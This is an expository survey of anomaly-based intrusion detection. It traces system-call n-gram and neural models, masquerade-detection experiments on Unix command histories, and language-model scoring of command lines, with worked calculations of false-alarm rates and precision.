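Choosing jobs at random hides drift, because the profile then includes jobs from the last days of the recording. Using the first 700 jobs avoids this, and the low rate suggests that printing at the lab changed little over the two weeks.

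One or two false alarms a day from 77 machines take little work to check. But half of the alarms would be real only if somebody attacked the printing program about once a day, and a security officer would want to monitor many other programs too. The researchers hesitated to draw firm conclusions from one program and one attack, especially as they had set the threshold to catch that attack.

They investigated several of the false alarms and found something unusual behind each:

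- One machine lacked the file through which `lpr` contacts the print server.
- One job was so large that the disk had no room left for the log.
- Some jobs used symbolic links, which are files that point to other files.
- Some came from a separately administered machine with a very different configuration.

Hofmeyr and colleagues argued that the first two were not really false alarms, because both revealed a problem that needed fixing. The other two were legitimate uses that the profile did not yet cover. In the test with the first 700 jobs, three of the six false alarms came from the missing file and the other three from symbolic links.

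The researchers had also built an artificial profile of `lpr` from test jobs that included symbolic links, so a few deliberate tests could probably have prevented half of the six alarms. Such tests help only with uses that somebody thinks of in advance, and a new machine with an unfamiliar configuration is harder to anticipate.

### Four models of the same calls

The n-gram method ignores how often a sequence occurs, so a more sophisticated model might do better. In 1999 Warrender, Forrest and Pearlmutter, in *Detecting Intrusions Using System Calls*, compared four models on recordings of eight programs, including 44.5 million calls from a working mail server:

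- The n-gram method, now named stide, raised an alarm when enough of the last 20 windows were missing from the profile.
- A variant called t-stide also treated a sequence as missing if it made up less than 0.001 percent of the training data.
- RIPPER, a program that learns rules, predicted the last call in each window from the earlier ones. A call that broke a reliable rule counted as a mismatch.
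- A hidden Markov model assumed that the program moves between unobserved states, each with its own probabilities for the next call and the next state. It flagged calls that required an improbable step.

Warrender and colleagues chose thresholds at which each model caught at least 95 percent of the intrusions. At those thresholds, the false alarm rates differed more between programs than between models. Hidden Markov models were the most accurate on average, but training one on the largest data set took about two months, compared with a few hours for the other methods. The plain n-gram method was almost as accurate. The researchers concluded that choosing what to monitor mattered more than choosing the model.

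The variant that treated rare sequences as suspicious, t-stide, consistently did worst. In these data, whether a sequence had occurred at all in normal use was a better sign that it was harmless than how often it had occurred. A few sequences dominate many of the recordings. In one, a screen-locking program left running for two days mostly repeated the same five calls. This repetition made many other normal sequences extremely rare by comparison, so t-stide flagged them.

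Hidden Markov models handled one kind of harmless variation better than the n-gram method. If a program makes a certain call one, three or four times in a row during training, a hidden Markov model will probably accept two in a row later, while the n-gram method will report mismatches. In all the data that Warrender and colleagues had studied, mismatches of this kind were false alarms.

All four models raised more false alarms on the New Mexico recordings of `lpr` than on the MIT ones. The New Mexico data covered fifteen months, and the researchers suspected that the network and the users' habits had changed in that time. They did not test this explanation. `sendmail` had one of the highest false alarm rates, even though its training set was the largest.

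These rates are easy to misread because they depend on what is counted. Warrender and colleagues counted false alarms per window or per call. A recording often has about a thousand calls, so they pointed out that a false alarm rate of 0.1 percent is roughly equivalent to flagging every run of the program. Converting the earlier `lpr` result to a per-call rate makes it look better than it was. By their counts, an MIT print job averaged nearly 1,100 calls, so one false alarm in 100 jobs is about one in 110,000 calls. That is close to Axelsson's target of 1 in 100,000 events, but it still meant two false alarms a day from a single program.

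### Why the window had to be six calls long

Hofmeyr and colleagues tried windows from 2 to 30 calls long. One recording of the decode attack was undetectable with windows shorter than six calls, and increasing the length beyond six made little difference. Other researchers adopted a length of six without knowing why it worked, until Tan and Maxion (2002) found an explanation in *Why 6?*.

A foreign sequence is one that never occurs in the normal recordings. It is a minimal foreign sequence if all the shorter sequences within it do occur there. In the seven-call example above, `read, mmap, open` is a minimal foreign sequence of length 3. The normal run contains both `read, mmap` and `mmap, open`, but never all three calls in that order. A detector with a window of two calls misses the sequence because both pairs match the profile, while a window of three calls produces a mismatch.

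Tan and Maxion tested this on artificial data. They inserted minimal foreign sequences of 2 to 9 symbols into a regular stream of a million symbols and ran stide with windows of 2 to 15. Stide detected a foreign sequence only if the window was at least as long as the sequence. The shortest foreign sequence in the troublesome decode recording was six calls long, so six was the smallest window that could detect every attack in that collection, but it has no special significance for other data. They cite another team that found a window of two worked as well as six.

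A defender cannot know how long the shortest foreign sequence in a future attack will be. Longer windows can catch more attacks, but they also make more harmless behaviour look unfamiliar, so building the profile takes more training data. Warrender and colleagues needed much more for windows of ten calls than for windows of six.

Tan and Maxion also tested a Markov model, which estimates the probability of each symbol from the ones just before it. It found the inserted sequences at every window length. They had built those sequences from pieces that were rare in the training data, and a model that uses probabilities can respond to rare pieces as well as foreign ones. However, the rest of the test data contained only common sequences, so the experiment couldn't measure how many harmless rare sequences the model would flag in real use. The poor results of t-stide suggest there could be many.

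### Neural models of system calls

A neural network can use more context than a fixed window. *LSTM-Based System-Call Language Modeling and Robust Ensemble Method* (Kim, Yi and colleagues, 2016) treated system calls as words. It used an LSTM, a type of neural network that carries a memory along a sequence, to predict each call from all the earlier ones. A recording's anomaly score was its average surprise per call. The paper combined three such networks and tested them on ADFA-LD, a public collection of recordings made on a Linux computer around 2012.

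At the threshold that caught 90 percent of attacks, the networks flagged 16 percent of the harmless recordings. In earlier published results, the n-gram method flagged 23 percent at the same hit rate, and a hidden Markov model flagged 42 percent. A method that used hand-designed features flagged 13 percent.

The networks improved on n-grams, but a false alarm rate of 16 percent is very high. On the test set of 746 attack recordings and 4,372 harmless ones, they would have raised about 670 true alarms and 700 false ones. Roughly half of the alarms would have been false, even though attacks made up 15 percent of the recordings. If attacks were 1 in 1,000 recordings, only about 0.6 percent of the alarms would be true.

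A second experiment gave more encouraging results on unfamiliar but harmless behaviour. Kim and colleagues trained a network on recordings from one computer system and tested it on `lpr` recordings from the University of New Mexico. It caught 99.8 percent of the attack recordings and flagged 5.5 percent of the harmless ones, nearly as good a result as training on the New Mexico data gave. A list of sequences would probably transfer less well, since the MIT and New Mexico profiles had few sequences in common. Still, at the MIT lab's rate of printing, 5.5 percent would mean eleven false alarms a day.

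Kim and colleagues did not expect more training data to remove the problem. They wrote that covering every normal pattern is often impossible, because system calls are so varied and keep changing. Recordings made under staged conditions are easier to collect but may misrepresent normal use.

Recent work has made the models faster and somewhat more accurate. Gungor, Kale and colleagues (2025), in *LIGHT-HIDS*, trained a small neural network to turn each sequence of calls into a point, with normal sequences packed closely together, and then scored how isolated each new point was. They designed it for small devices, and it ran up to 75 times faster than competing models. They reported F1 scores, which combine precision and hit rate in a single number between 0 and 1:

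| | Password guessing | SQL injection |
|---|---|---|
| LIGHT-HIDS | 0.973 | 0.766 |
| Best earlier neural model for system calls | 0.958 | 0.735 |
| One-class support vector machine | 0.955 | 0.732 |

The support vector machine, an older method that draws a boundary around normal data, here used features from a neural network. As in 1999, the choice among the better models mattered far less than the data. Brute-force password guessing causes repeated login failures, which leave a distinctive pattern of system calls. In SQL injection, an attacker hides database commands in the input to an application. Scores were lower for this attack, probably because the database responds by running a query, as it does in normal use.

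These scores are a poor guide to precision on a working computer, because F1 depends on how common attacks are in the test set. The threshold is a better guide. Gungor and colleagues set it two standard deviations above the average score of normal sequences and assumed that the scores roughly follow a normal distribution. On that assumption, about 2.3 percent of harmless sequences would exceed the threshold, which is over 2,000 times Axelsson's target rate. The 1980 study used much the same rule.

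According to *Whetstones* (2026), the line of work that began with n-grams has improved what monitors can observe more than how they detect attacks. Current tools such as Falco and Tracee collect detailed events from inside the Linux kernel but mainly check them against rules.

### New behaviour that is legitimate

These detectors ignore most of what varies between uses of a program, so they tolerate some kinds of novelty. When Hofmeyr and colleagues built the `sendmail` profile, the sender, recipient and topic of a message made little or no difference. A user can therefore write to a new correspondent about a new topic without causing an alarm.

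Leaving file names out of the profile also hides some attacks. Suppose a detector had a profile of `tar`. Packing up the database directory for the first time would involve much the same calls as packing up any other large directory, so the detector would probably not raise a false alarm about the migration or a true one about the theft. Hofmeyr and colleagues acknowledged that their method would miss an intruder with a stolen password, or a user who broke the rules without exploiting a privileged program.

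Each profile applies to one version of a program, in one configuration, at one site. The researchers resent their test messages and built a new profile for every operating system and `sendmail` configuration they tried. This avoided the false alarms that a change of configuration would have caused, so nobody measured them.

Some of the attack recordings in the 1999 comparison came from programs that real intruders had replaced with versions containing a back door. Warrender and colleagues found these easy to detect because the intruders' copy was a different version from the original. An official upgrade also installs a different version, so it would probably raise the same alarm. The 1996 design did not allow a profile to change over time. Recording a new profile after each upgrade could capture the activity of an intruder who is already present, and the detector would then treat that activity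 as normal.

An administrator knows when he upgrades a mail program and can plan a new recording, but people start new tasks without notice, and each may use dozens of programs. Hofmeyr and colleagues suspected that their simple method worked because programs behave so regularly, and thought that a detector for users might need probabilities instead.

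## Experiments on the command histories of users

People behave less regularly than mail programs, and detectors that monitor people are harder to test. Schonlau and colleagues pointed out that some intrusions go unnoticed and that system operators are reluctant to publish data about the rest. Researchers have therefore relied mostly on masquerade experiments, which insert one user's commands into another user's history to simulate an intruder.

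### Fifty accounts and twenty stand-ins

In their 2001 experiment, Schonlau and colleagues used the first 15,000 commands from each of about 70 Unix users. Some users had issued that many within days, and others over several months. The log held program names without arguments. The researchers chose 50 users at random as victims and used the other 20 as intruders.

They divided each victim's history into 150 blocks of 100 commands. They used the first 50 blocks, which they assumed to be free of real intruders, to build the profile. In the remaining 100, if no intruder was present, one appeared in the next block with a probability of 1 percent. An intruder who was present stayed for another block with a probability of 80 percent. Every inserted block contained only the intruder's commands.

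The test data contained 40 masquerades, which filled 237 of the 5,000 blocks (4.74 percent). Half of them lasted four blocks or fewer, and 21 of the 50 users had no intruder. The analysts did not know how many intruders there were or where they appeared. The team ran the experiment only once, to avoid any appearance of picking the best of several runs.

### How the detectors scored a block

The simplest method, called uniqueness, looks for commands that are new to the user, and gives them more weight if few other people use them:

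```
command new to the user:    + (1 − users who have run it / 50)
command the user has run:   − (1 − users who have run it / 50)
                                × this user's share of its use
score of the block:         total for its 100 commands / 100
```

The detector raised an alarm when the score passed 0.2319, a threshold that 1 percent of the blocks in the training data would have exceeded. If an administrator installs a monitoring tool that nobody at the site has run before, each use adds 1 to the total, so 24 uses in one block are enough for an alarm even if the other commands add nothing. An intruder who runs `tar` from the account of someone who has never used it adds only 0.02 each time if the other 49 users have all used it, so even a hundred `tar` commands in a row would not raise an alarm.

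Uniqueness ignores the order of commands. A Markov model uses it, by predicting each command from the one before. DuMouchel (1999), in *Computer Intrusion Detection Based on Bayes Factors for Comparing Command Transition Probabilities*, recorded how often each user followed one command with another, and then compared two explanations of each new block:

```
                P(block, if somebody else issued the commands)
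Bayes factor = ------------------------------------------------
                P(block, if the user's habits still hold)
```

A Bayes factor above 1 favours the intruder. The score is its logarithm, which lets the evidence from successive commands simply add up.

The numerator supplies a term of the odds formula that most anomaly detectors leave out, but it is not based on data from attackers. DuMouchel remarked that a database of intrusions could have provided the figures, if one had existed. He instead used the command frequencies of ordinary users and assumed that an intruder would draw commands from a similar mixture in no particular order.

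Most pairs of commands never occur in a user's history. If the model gave them a probability of zero, a single new pair would make the Bayes factor infinite. DuMouchel avoided this by blending the observed frequency of the pair with the user's overall frequency for the second command:

```
P(next | previous) = (times the pair occurred + ν × overall frequency of next)
                     / (times the previous command occurred + ν)
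```

The data determine ν, which is large when the previous command is a weak predictor of the next one. In a hypothetical example, a user has run `sed`, a text editing tool, 50 times and has never run `ln`, which creates links between files, immediately afterward. Overall, `ln` makes up 1 percent of his commands. If ν is 10, the probability of `ln` after `sed` is (0 + 10 × 0.01) / (50 + 10), or about 0.17 percent. An intruder who uses `ln` for 1 percent of commands would be six times as likely to run it after `sed`, so observing this pair of commands multiplies the Bayes factor by six.

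The multistep Markov model predicts the next command from each of the previous ten and takes a weighted average of the predictions. To keep this manageable, it treats the rarest 1 percent or so of a user's commands as a single item called "other". If more than a fifth of a block falls under "other", which happened 8 percent of the time, the detector ignores order and uses command frequencies. Its score measures how much better the block fits the best-matching other user than the owner of the account.

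The experiment included three more methods:

- Compression appended the block to the user's history and counted the extra bytes after compressing the file, since familiar material takes up less space.
- Sequence matching, from Lane and Brodley (1997), in *An Application of Machine Learning to Anomaly Detection*, compared the latest ten commands with every run of ten in the profile.
- IPAM predicted the next command and counted how often the right one was among its four best guesses.

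### Hundreds of false alarms for each intruder

The first four methods in the table were designed for a false alarm rate of 1 percent, but none achieved it. The precision figures are calculated from the error rates that Schonlau and colleagues reported.

| Method | False alarm rate | Intruders' blocks missed | Precision at the experiment's base rate | Precision if 1 block in 10,000 is hostile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
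| Uniqueness | 1.4% | 60.6% | 58% | 0.3% |
| One-step Markov | 6.7% | 30.7% | 34% | 0.1% |
| Multistep Markov | 3.2% | 50.7% | 43% | 0.2% |
| Compression | 5.0% | 65.8% | 25% | 0.07% |
| Sequence matching | 3.7% | 63.2% | 33% | 0.1% |
| IPAM | 2.7% | 58.9% | 43% | 0.2% |

In the experiment, uniqueness raised about 93 true alarms and 67 false ones, which a security officer might find acceptable. The one-step Markov test caught about 164 of the intruders' blocks but raised about 319 false alarms. If 1 block in 10,000 were hostile, uniqueness would raise about 355 false alarms for every true one, and the Markov test nearly 970. Even that assumption favors the detectors, since it is five times Axelsson's rate of 2 in 100,000, though he was counting much smaller events.

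Each method used its own threshold, so the table does not show which is best. When Schonlau and colleagues varied the thresholds, the best methods missed about 70 percent of the intruders' blocks at a false alarm rate of 1 percent, and about 30 percent at a rate of 5 percent. Uniqueness did best between those rates. At rates below 0.5 percent, where a detector for rare attacks would have to operate, IPAM and sequence matching did better. If 1 block in 10,000 were hostile, even a detector that caught every hostile block at a false alarm rate of 0.5 percent would have a precision of only 2 percent.

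Counting whole masquerades instead of blocks shows roughly how long detection took. At a false alarm rate of 1 percent, the detectors caught 15 to 30 percent of masquerades in the first block. After about ten blocks, or a thousand commands, all but the compression method had caught 40 to 50 percent.

The team's own four methods often either all detected an intruder or all missed it, while their false alarms tended to fall on different users. Requiring two methods to agree might therefore remove many false alarms without missing many more intruders. Some false alarms would remain, because several methods raised them together for a few users. Schonlau and colleagues wrote that it would not be sensible to rely on any of the methods alone, and suggested combining them with signature rules or with other measurements, such as typing rhythm.

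### When a user's habits change

False alarms often came in long runs, probably because a user who starts a new project keeps using its commands for many blocks. None of the team's four methods updates the user's profile with blocks that raised an alarm, so the profile does not adapt to new work while that work is being flagged.

A user's profile needs some updating because people's habits change, but updating can also add an intruder's habits to the profile. Uniqueness is especially vulnerable because an intruder who runs mostly common commands can score just below zero and get a few of his own commands added. Schonlau and colleagues therefore set a stricter threshold for adding a block to the profile than for treating it as harmless. The one-step Markov test added a block only if the blocks immediately before and after it raised no alarm, and it halved the weight of old commands with every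 5,000 new ones.

Updating the user profiles improved uniqueness and the multistep Markov model, even though it could have added some intruders' commands to the profiles. It made sequence matching and compression worse. The compression method replaced a user's history with the latest 5,000 commands whenever these had raised no alarm. The new history therefore contained only blocks with fairly low scores, which lowered the average score and so lowered the threshold. After a while, the user's ordinary variation was enough to cross it.

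In their 1997 study of sequence matching, Lane and Brodley used the shell histories of four graduate students, covering about four months, and did not update the profiles. They kept command names and options but replaced file names with a count, so the archiving command from the database server would become `tar -czf <2>`. Their similarity measure favours adjacent matches. The first match in a run scores 1, the second 2 and the third 3, so three adjacent matches score 6, while three isolated ones score 3. Scores for single sequences varied too much to be useful, so the detector averaged the scores of 80 sequences.

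With these averages, the detector correctly attributed one student's later commands 99 percent of the time, but another's only 70 percent of the time, a false alarm rate of 30 percent. It also mistook 55 percent of one student's commands for another's.

Lane and Brodley (1998), in *Approaches to Online Learning and Concept Drift for User Identification*, then followed eight users for more than a year and compared ways of updating a profile. They set the initial thresholds for a false alarm rate of 2 percent. For one user, whom they called user 2, the results after 15,000 commands and other items were:

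| | User 2's own commands accepted | User 3 detected | User 4 detected | User 6 detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profile never updated | 83% | 96% | 96% | 95% |
| Profile updated when its match with the user worsened | 97% | 53% | 26% | 35% |

Without updates, the false alarm rate rose to 17 percent as the user's habits changed. Updating reduced it to about 3 percent, but the detector then missed between half and three quarters of the other users' commands.

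For user 5, the same policy had the opposite effect. The detector accepted only 58 percent of the user's own commands, compared with 81 percent without updates, and became better at detecting other people. Lane and Brodley blamed the rule that only sequences already judged normal could enter the profile. If a user's new habits lie outside the current profile, the detector rejects them all and the profile becomes narrower.

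The choice of threshold involved a similar trade-off. In tests on user 1, thresholds based on the whole history accepted 81 percent of the user's own commands but caught only 7 percent of another user's. Thresholds based on recent data caught 96 percent of that other user's commands but accepted only 51 percent of user 1's own. Shifting the thresholds with the trend in similarity scores often gave a better balance. However, an unfamiliar sequence may come from the owner changing tasks or from an intruder, and adjusting the thresholds does not give the detector the information it needs to distinguish them.

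### Telling people apart

During the first eight blocks of one masquerade in user 9's account in the 2001 data, scores rose for the methods based on transitions between commands and fell for uniqueness and compression. Schonlau and colleagues found about 700 commands that repeated the same three names, `sed`, `ln` and `sh`. User 9 had run all three before, so the uniqueness method detected no new commands, and the repetition made the blocks easy to compress. But user 9 had never run `ln` directly after `sed`, or `sh` directly after `ln`, so the transition methods raised alarms.

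A person is unlikely to type three commands in rotation for so long. A script probably ran them, since the log also recorded commands inside scripts. Half of the methods caught this "intruder" because one of the 20 stand-ins had run a repetitive job that user 9 had not. If user 9 had started using the same script, those methods would have raised the same alarm.

All the intruders in the experiment were ordinary users doing ordinary work, and the data contained no known malicious activity. A hit therefore shows that the detector detected a change of author, but not that it can recognize malice. Lane and Brodley explicitly assumed that anything absent from a user's history came from somebody else, which is false when, for example, a user runs their first database migration.

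Command histories reveal a good deal about who typed them. *User identification through command history analysis* applied methods for identifying who wrote a text and picked out individuals from groups of 25 to 97 people with high accuracy. This would help detect a stolen account, but not misuse by the account's owner.

Schonlau and colleagues defended their design as a deliberately hard test. A real intruder would probably behave more strangely than a colleague doing normal work, and telling strange behaviour from normal behaviour is easier than telling normal users apart. Using ordinary users in place of intruders also avoided assumptions about how intruders behave, which could have limited the test to known attacks.

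The defence is reasonable for the hit rate, since a real thief might well be easier to catch. It does not apply to false alarms, which come from the owners' own commands and would have been much the same with any intruder. If 1 block in 10,000 were hostile, uniqueness would have a precision of only 0.7 percent at its false alarm rate of 1.4 percent, even if it caught every hostile block.

In one respect, the experiment may have been easier than real life. Almost half of the command names in the training data appeared in only one user's history, and DuMouchel suggested that some were private commands that users had defined for themselves. The inserted blocks included the stand-in's private commands, which were conspicuous in the victim's history. A thief using a stolen account would have the owner's private commands available instead of his own.

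### Better classifiers and fuller command lines

Many researchers later used the same data. *Masquerade detection augmented with error analysis* (Maxion and Townsend, 2004) reported a 56 percent improvement in detection with a naive Bayes classifier, a simple method often used to sort texts by topic. The classifier compares how often the owner and the other users run each command, and multiplies the ratios as if the commands were independent. If a text editor makes up 5 percent of the owner's commands and 1 percent of everyone else's, each use of it divides the odds of an intruder by five.

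*Masquerade Detection Using a Taxonomy-Based Multinomial Modeling Approach in UNIX Systems*, by Ben Salem and Stolfo, lists the error rates of this and other methods. Naive Bayes with updating caught 61.5 percent of the intruders' blocks and raised false alarms on 1.3 percent of harmless blocks, compared with 66.2 percent and 4.6 percent without updating. In *Using Self-Consistent Naive-Bayes to Detect Masquerades*, Yung (2004) raised the hit rate to 75 percent at a false alarm rate of 1.3 percent by letting the classifier revise its classification of earlier sessions as later ones came in.

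These improve on the six original methods. At the experiment's base rate, Yung's classifier has a precision of 74 percent. But if only 1 block in 10,000 were hostile, its precision would be 0.6 percent, because its false alarm rate is almost the same as that of the uniqueness method.

Naive Bayes also uses other users' command histories to model the intruder. This raises privacy problems and requires retraining whenever somebody joins or leaves. Ben Salem and Stolfo cite an earlier experiment in which detectors trained only on the owner's commands did about as well. The other users' commands therefore seem to have added little information about what an intruder would do, and an organization could build each user's profile from that user's commands alone.

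Maxion and Townsend also reported encouraging results with sequences of 10 commands instead of 100, which they considered more realistic. They examined the classifier's mistakes to find out why some users were easier victims than others and why some made better masqueraders. They concluded that a serious flaw in this type of data hinders detection.

Maxion (2003), in *Masquerade Detection Using Enriched Command Lines*, tested whether the lack of detail was holding detectors back. The earlier data contained truncated command lines, which keep the program name and drop everything else. Enriched lines also include options, arguments, information about aliases (a user's own abbreviations for commands) and the punctuation that connects several commands on one line. These two harmless and potentially harmful lines are identical after truncation:

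```
tar -xzf holiday-photos.tar.gz
tar -czf /tmp/data.tar.gz /usr/local/pgsql/data
```

The enriched version shows that one unpacks photographs and the other archives a database. Maxion needed different data for the experiment because the 2001 log did not include arguments. Khalilian (2021) reports a hit rate of 82.1 percent for Maxion and Townsend's method on the Greenberg collection, which contains the command histories of 168 users. This is higher than any hit rate above, but the collections contain different people and different work, so the difference does not measure the value of arguments. Judging precision also requires the false alarm rate.

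There is a strong case for keeping arguments, whatever their effect on that score. A personal directory name or a favourite option helps identify who typed a command, while the path to a valuable database gives a clue to the command's purpose. Both kinds of information count equally in a masquerade experiment. Arguments also make many more harmless lines unique, so a detector that treats every new line as suspicious could gain useful detail but lose precision.

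### Looking for what a thief does

Ben Salem and Stolfo, in *Masquerade Attack Detection Using a Search-Behavior Modeling Approach*, objected that mixing ordinary users' commands does not represent malicious intent. They tried to model how a masquerader would search for files. An account's owner usually knows where files are and searches for them in a limited way. A masquerader has to look around first, so he should search more often and with less focus.

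They first replaced individual commands with 14 categories, such as information gathering, process management and communications. A programmer who switches compilers then looks no different from before, because both compilers belong to the same category. On the 2001 data, a support vector machine trained on each owner's command frequencies flagged 66 percent of harmless blocks. Using categories reduced this only to 61 percent and lowered the hit rate from 99 to 95 percent.

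The search experiment used new data from two groups of students. Thirty-four computer science students installed monitoring software on their own Windows computers and supplied an average of about five days of normal activity each. Another 14 students played thieves and had 15 minutes to search an unfamiliar file system containing realistic patent applications, personal information and account credentials. In their scenario, they had money troubles and a co-worker had won an undeserved promotion. Their task was to find data on his computer that they could use for financial gain.

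In each ten-second period of activity, the detector counted searches, other actions, actions started by the user, window changes and new processes. With these five measurements, it flagged 86 percent of the thieves' periods and 13 percent of the owners'. Ben Salem and Stolfo then added two measurements of context, the total number of running processes and the number of open document editors. The hit rate rose to 100 percent and the false alarm rate fell to 0.1 percent.

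Those last two measurements may have made the task too easy. The owners' data came from their own computers, while all the thieves used the same prepared file system. The number of running processes can differ between computers regardless of who uses them, so the detector may partly have learned to recognize the thieves' computer. Ben Salem and Stolfo acknowledged a related limit. Because they kept the thieves' data separate from the owners', the result applies only to a masquerader who starts a new session, not to one who takes over a session the owner left open.

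The detector makes a decision every ten seconds, so even a false alarm rate of 0.1 percent produces more than 60 false alarms a week on a computer that is always on. To compare this rate with the earlier experiments, Ben Salem and Stolfo assumed that a user issues a command every 20 seconds, so a block of 100 takes about half an hour. They proposed flagging a half-hour if at least two of its 180 ten-second periods looked abnormal. If false alarms are independent, this rule flags 1.4 percent of harmless half-hours, which they gave as their overall false alarm rate. They calculated this figure from the 0.1 percent rate, and its resemblance to the 1.4 percent for uniqueness is a coincidence.

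The independence assumption looks doubtful. When the researchers issued only one alert for three false alarms in a row, the weekly total fell from more than 60 to about 21. Independent false alarms at a rate of 1 in 1,000 would hardly ever come three in a row, so the observed ones must have been clustered, like those in the 2001 experiment. If each of the 21 alerts fell in a separate half-hour, the detector would flag about 6 percent of harmless half-hours instead of 1.4 percent.

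The approach still has an advantage over the masquerade experiments because it starts from a reason why a thief would behave differently. Using only the five measurements of activity, the detector caught most of the periods that came from thieves. But an intruder who already knows where the database is doesn't need to search. An administrator taking over an unfamiliar server does, and the study had no comparison group of people searching an unfamiliar computer for a legitimate purpose.

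Ben Salem and Stolfo planned to combine search behaviour with decoy files, which look valuable but which nobody needs for their work. If somebody searches widely and then opens a decoy, opening it strengthens the suspicion raised by the search. An owner who opens a decoy by accident probably would not have searched in an unusual way beforehand. However, a new administrator taking stock of the server might do both and cause a false alarm.

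## How language models score command lines, and how they do on test data

The masquerade experiments mostly reduced each command to a program name, so unpacking photographs and archiving a database with the same program looked identical. A language model can score the whole command line, including options and file paths. Researchers have used language models to measure how improbable a line is, to correct the line and see what changes, and to represent it as a vector and check whether normal commands lie nearby.

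### Perplexity worked out by hand

A language model splits a command line into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and estimates the probability of each token from the ones before it. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of the whole sequence (Jurafsky and Martin, *Speech and Language Processing*, 2025).

Suppose a model gives the words in the database server's archiving command the following invented probabilities. Each word counts as one token here, although real models usually split a path into several tokens.

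| Token | Probability, given the earlier tokens |
|---|---|
| `tar` | 0.5 |
| `-czf` | 0.25 |
| `/tmp/data.tar.gz` | 0.5 |
| `/usr/local/pgsql/data` | 0.01 |

The product is 0.000625, or 1 in 1,600. Longer lines nearly always have smaller products, so perplexity corrects for the number of tokens, T:

```
perplexity = (p1 × p2 × ... × pT)^(−1/T)
           = exp( −(ln p1 + ln p2 + ... + ln pT) / T )
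```

The line has four tokens, so its perplexity is the fourth root of 1,600, or about 6.3. On average, each token is as hard to predict as a choice among 6.3 equally likely tokens. If the last token were a directory that people often archive, with a probability of 0.5, the product would be 1 in 32 and the perplexity would be about 2.4.

So one rare argument can determine the score. The database path contributes 62 percent of the line's total surprise (the sum of the negative logarithms), and the other three tokens are the same in both versions.

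A longer line dilutes the effect. If the user adds 16 tokens to the original command, each with a probability of 0.5, the perplexity falls from 6.3 to 2.5, almost the same as for the harmless four-token version, though the line still archives the database. An intruder could do this deliberately by joining several routine commands to the harmful one.

Adding up the surprise instead of averaging it avoids the dilution but gives longer lines higher scores. The four-token command has a total surprise of 7.4, while a routine line of 20 tokens, each with a probability of 0.5, has a total of 13.9, so a detector that used the total would rank the routine line as more suspicious.

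Another option is to judge each token separately. *Good Enough to Learn* (2025), which looks for anomalies in the logs of vehicles' electronic control units, uses perplexity alongside a top-k rule. The rule flags any token that is not among the k tokens to which the model gives the highest probability. It can catch a rare token even when the rest of the line is routine, but it is more likely to raise a false alarm on a long line. If 1 percent of harmless tokens fall outside the top k, independently of each other, the rule flags at least one token in 4 percent of harmless four-token lines and 63 percent of harmless 100-token lines.

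All of these scores reflect only how likely a command line is in normal use. A likelihood ratio also requires the probability that an attacker would type the same line, which the model does not estimate.

### The same prediction with more context

A Markov model also estimates the probability of the next item, and its perplexity can be calculated in the same way. It differs from a language model in how many earlier items it uses and how it handles items that were not in its training data.

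Jurafsky and Martin illustrate the simplest version with 9,332 sentences that people typed or spoke to a restaurant guide. The word "want" occurred 927 times, and "to" followed it 608 times, so the estimated probability of "to" after "want" is 608/927, or 0.66. The words before "want" don't affect this estimate. The textbook also counts the 64 pairs that eight of the words can form. Half of these pairs never occurred, even though the eight words were chosen because they go together, and plain counting gives each missing pair a probability of zero.

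Such a model, applied to the words of the archiving command, would predict the database path from `/tmp/data.tar.gz` alone. A neural language model can also use `tar -czf` and, if its input includes earlier commands, the fact that somebody has just shut the database down. In that context it might give the path a much higher probability. That would make a false alarm less likely during a legitimate migration, but it would equally help a thief who shut the database down first to avoid detection.

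Unseen items also cause less trouble for a neural model. DuMouchel had to blend his counts with overall frequencies to avoid zero probabilities. A neural model gives every token in its vocabulary some probability, and it can represent an unfamiliar path by splitting it into familiar pieces such as `/usr/local/`. In *Log-based Anomaly Detection Without Log Parsing* (2021), a detector that split words this way caught 98 percent of the anomalies in one collection of system logs, compared with 96 percent without splitting and 88 percent with an older way of representing words. Splitting therefore accounted for only 2 of the 10 percentage points gained over the older method.

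More context doesn't always help much. *Pinpointing Anomaly Events in Logs from Stability Testing* (2022) compared an n-gram model with an LSTM, the neural network with memory that Kim and colleagues used on system calls. On a standard set of system logs, the n-gram model predicted the next event correctly 84.8 percent of the time and the LSTM 85.3 percent. But those logs are very repetitive, and people's command lines vary far more.

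### Unusual for the world or unusual for this server

A low probability means that a line is unlike the text the model learned from. For a model trained on public text and code, that text includes manuals, forum answers and other people's scripts. For a model trained on one site's logs, it is whatever people have done at that site. The two can disagree completely:

| Command | Model trained on public text and code | Model trained on this server's logs |
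|---|---|---|
| The first `tar` archive of the database directory | Fairly ordinary, since PostgreSQL's manual contains nearly the same command | Unusual |
| `acme-rotate --ring 7`, an invented in-house tool that runs every hour | Unusual | Ordinary |

A general model should therefore give lower anomaly scores than a site-specific model to common administrative commands that are new to the site. It should also give lower scores to well-known attack commands, because security guides and incident reports print those too. A site-specific model should stop flagging in-house tools, but every legitimate task that is new to the site will still be an outlier.

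Liu and Buford (2023), in *Anomaly Detection of Command Shell Sessions based on DistilBERT*, trained a model from scratch on a company's shell sessions because shell commands differ from human language. Otsu, Suzuki and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Heavy Log Curation*, instead fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B, a small public model, by continuing its training on harmless log entries. Fine-tuning improved detection, but 200,000 steps worked less well than 150,000. A fine-tuned model's score reflects both how unusual a command line is compared with the model's original training data and how unusual it is compared with the logs, and it is hard to tell which caused a particular alarm.

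### Restoring a damaged command

A model that predicts each token only from earlier ones has trouble after a mistake. Li, Keutchayan and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-based Self-supervised Anomaly Detection in Command Lines*, give this example, in which `rlogin` connects to another computer:

```
/user/grads/xxxxx rlogin vaxc -8
/user/grads/xxx rlogon vaxc -8
```

The second line is a damaged copy of the first. Their model gave the computer's name, `vaxc`, a probability of less than 1 percent after the misspelt `rlogon`, though the name was correct. Perplexity would count both the error in `rlogon` and its effect on `vaxc`.

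Li and colleagues therefore trained a model to repair commands:

1. During training, they removed, inserted or replaced tokens at random, and the model learned to produce the original line from the damaged one.
2. For a new line, the model writes the most likely correct version. If this is identical to what the user typed, there is no alarm.
3. If the versions differ, a program finds the differing tokens, much as software developers compare two versions of a file. It then recalculates the probabilities using the corrected tokens as context, which raises the probability of `vaxc` to 99.5 percent.
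4. For each typed token that was not the most likely one, the method divides its probability by that of the most likely token. The lowest ratio determines how anomalous the line is.

The ratio in the last step helps when many arguments are equally plausible. If 1,000 file names are equally likely to come next, each has a probability of only 0.001, but the ratio between any two is 1.

The repaired version also shows a reviewer which part of the line caused the alarm. For the first database migration, the model might replace the database path with a directory that the nightly backup uses. The reviewer would see what was new, but the administrator had made no mistake, and the repaired command would archive the wrong data.

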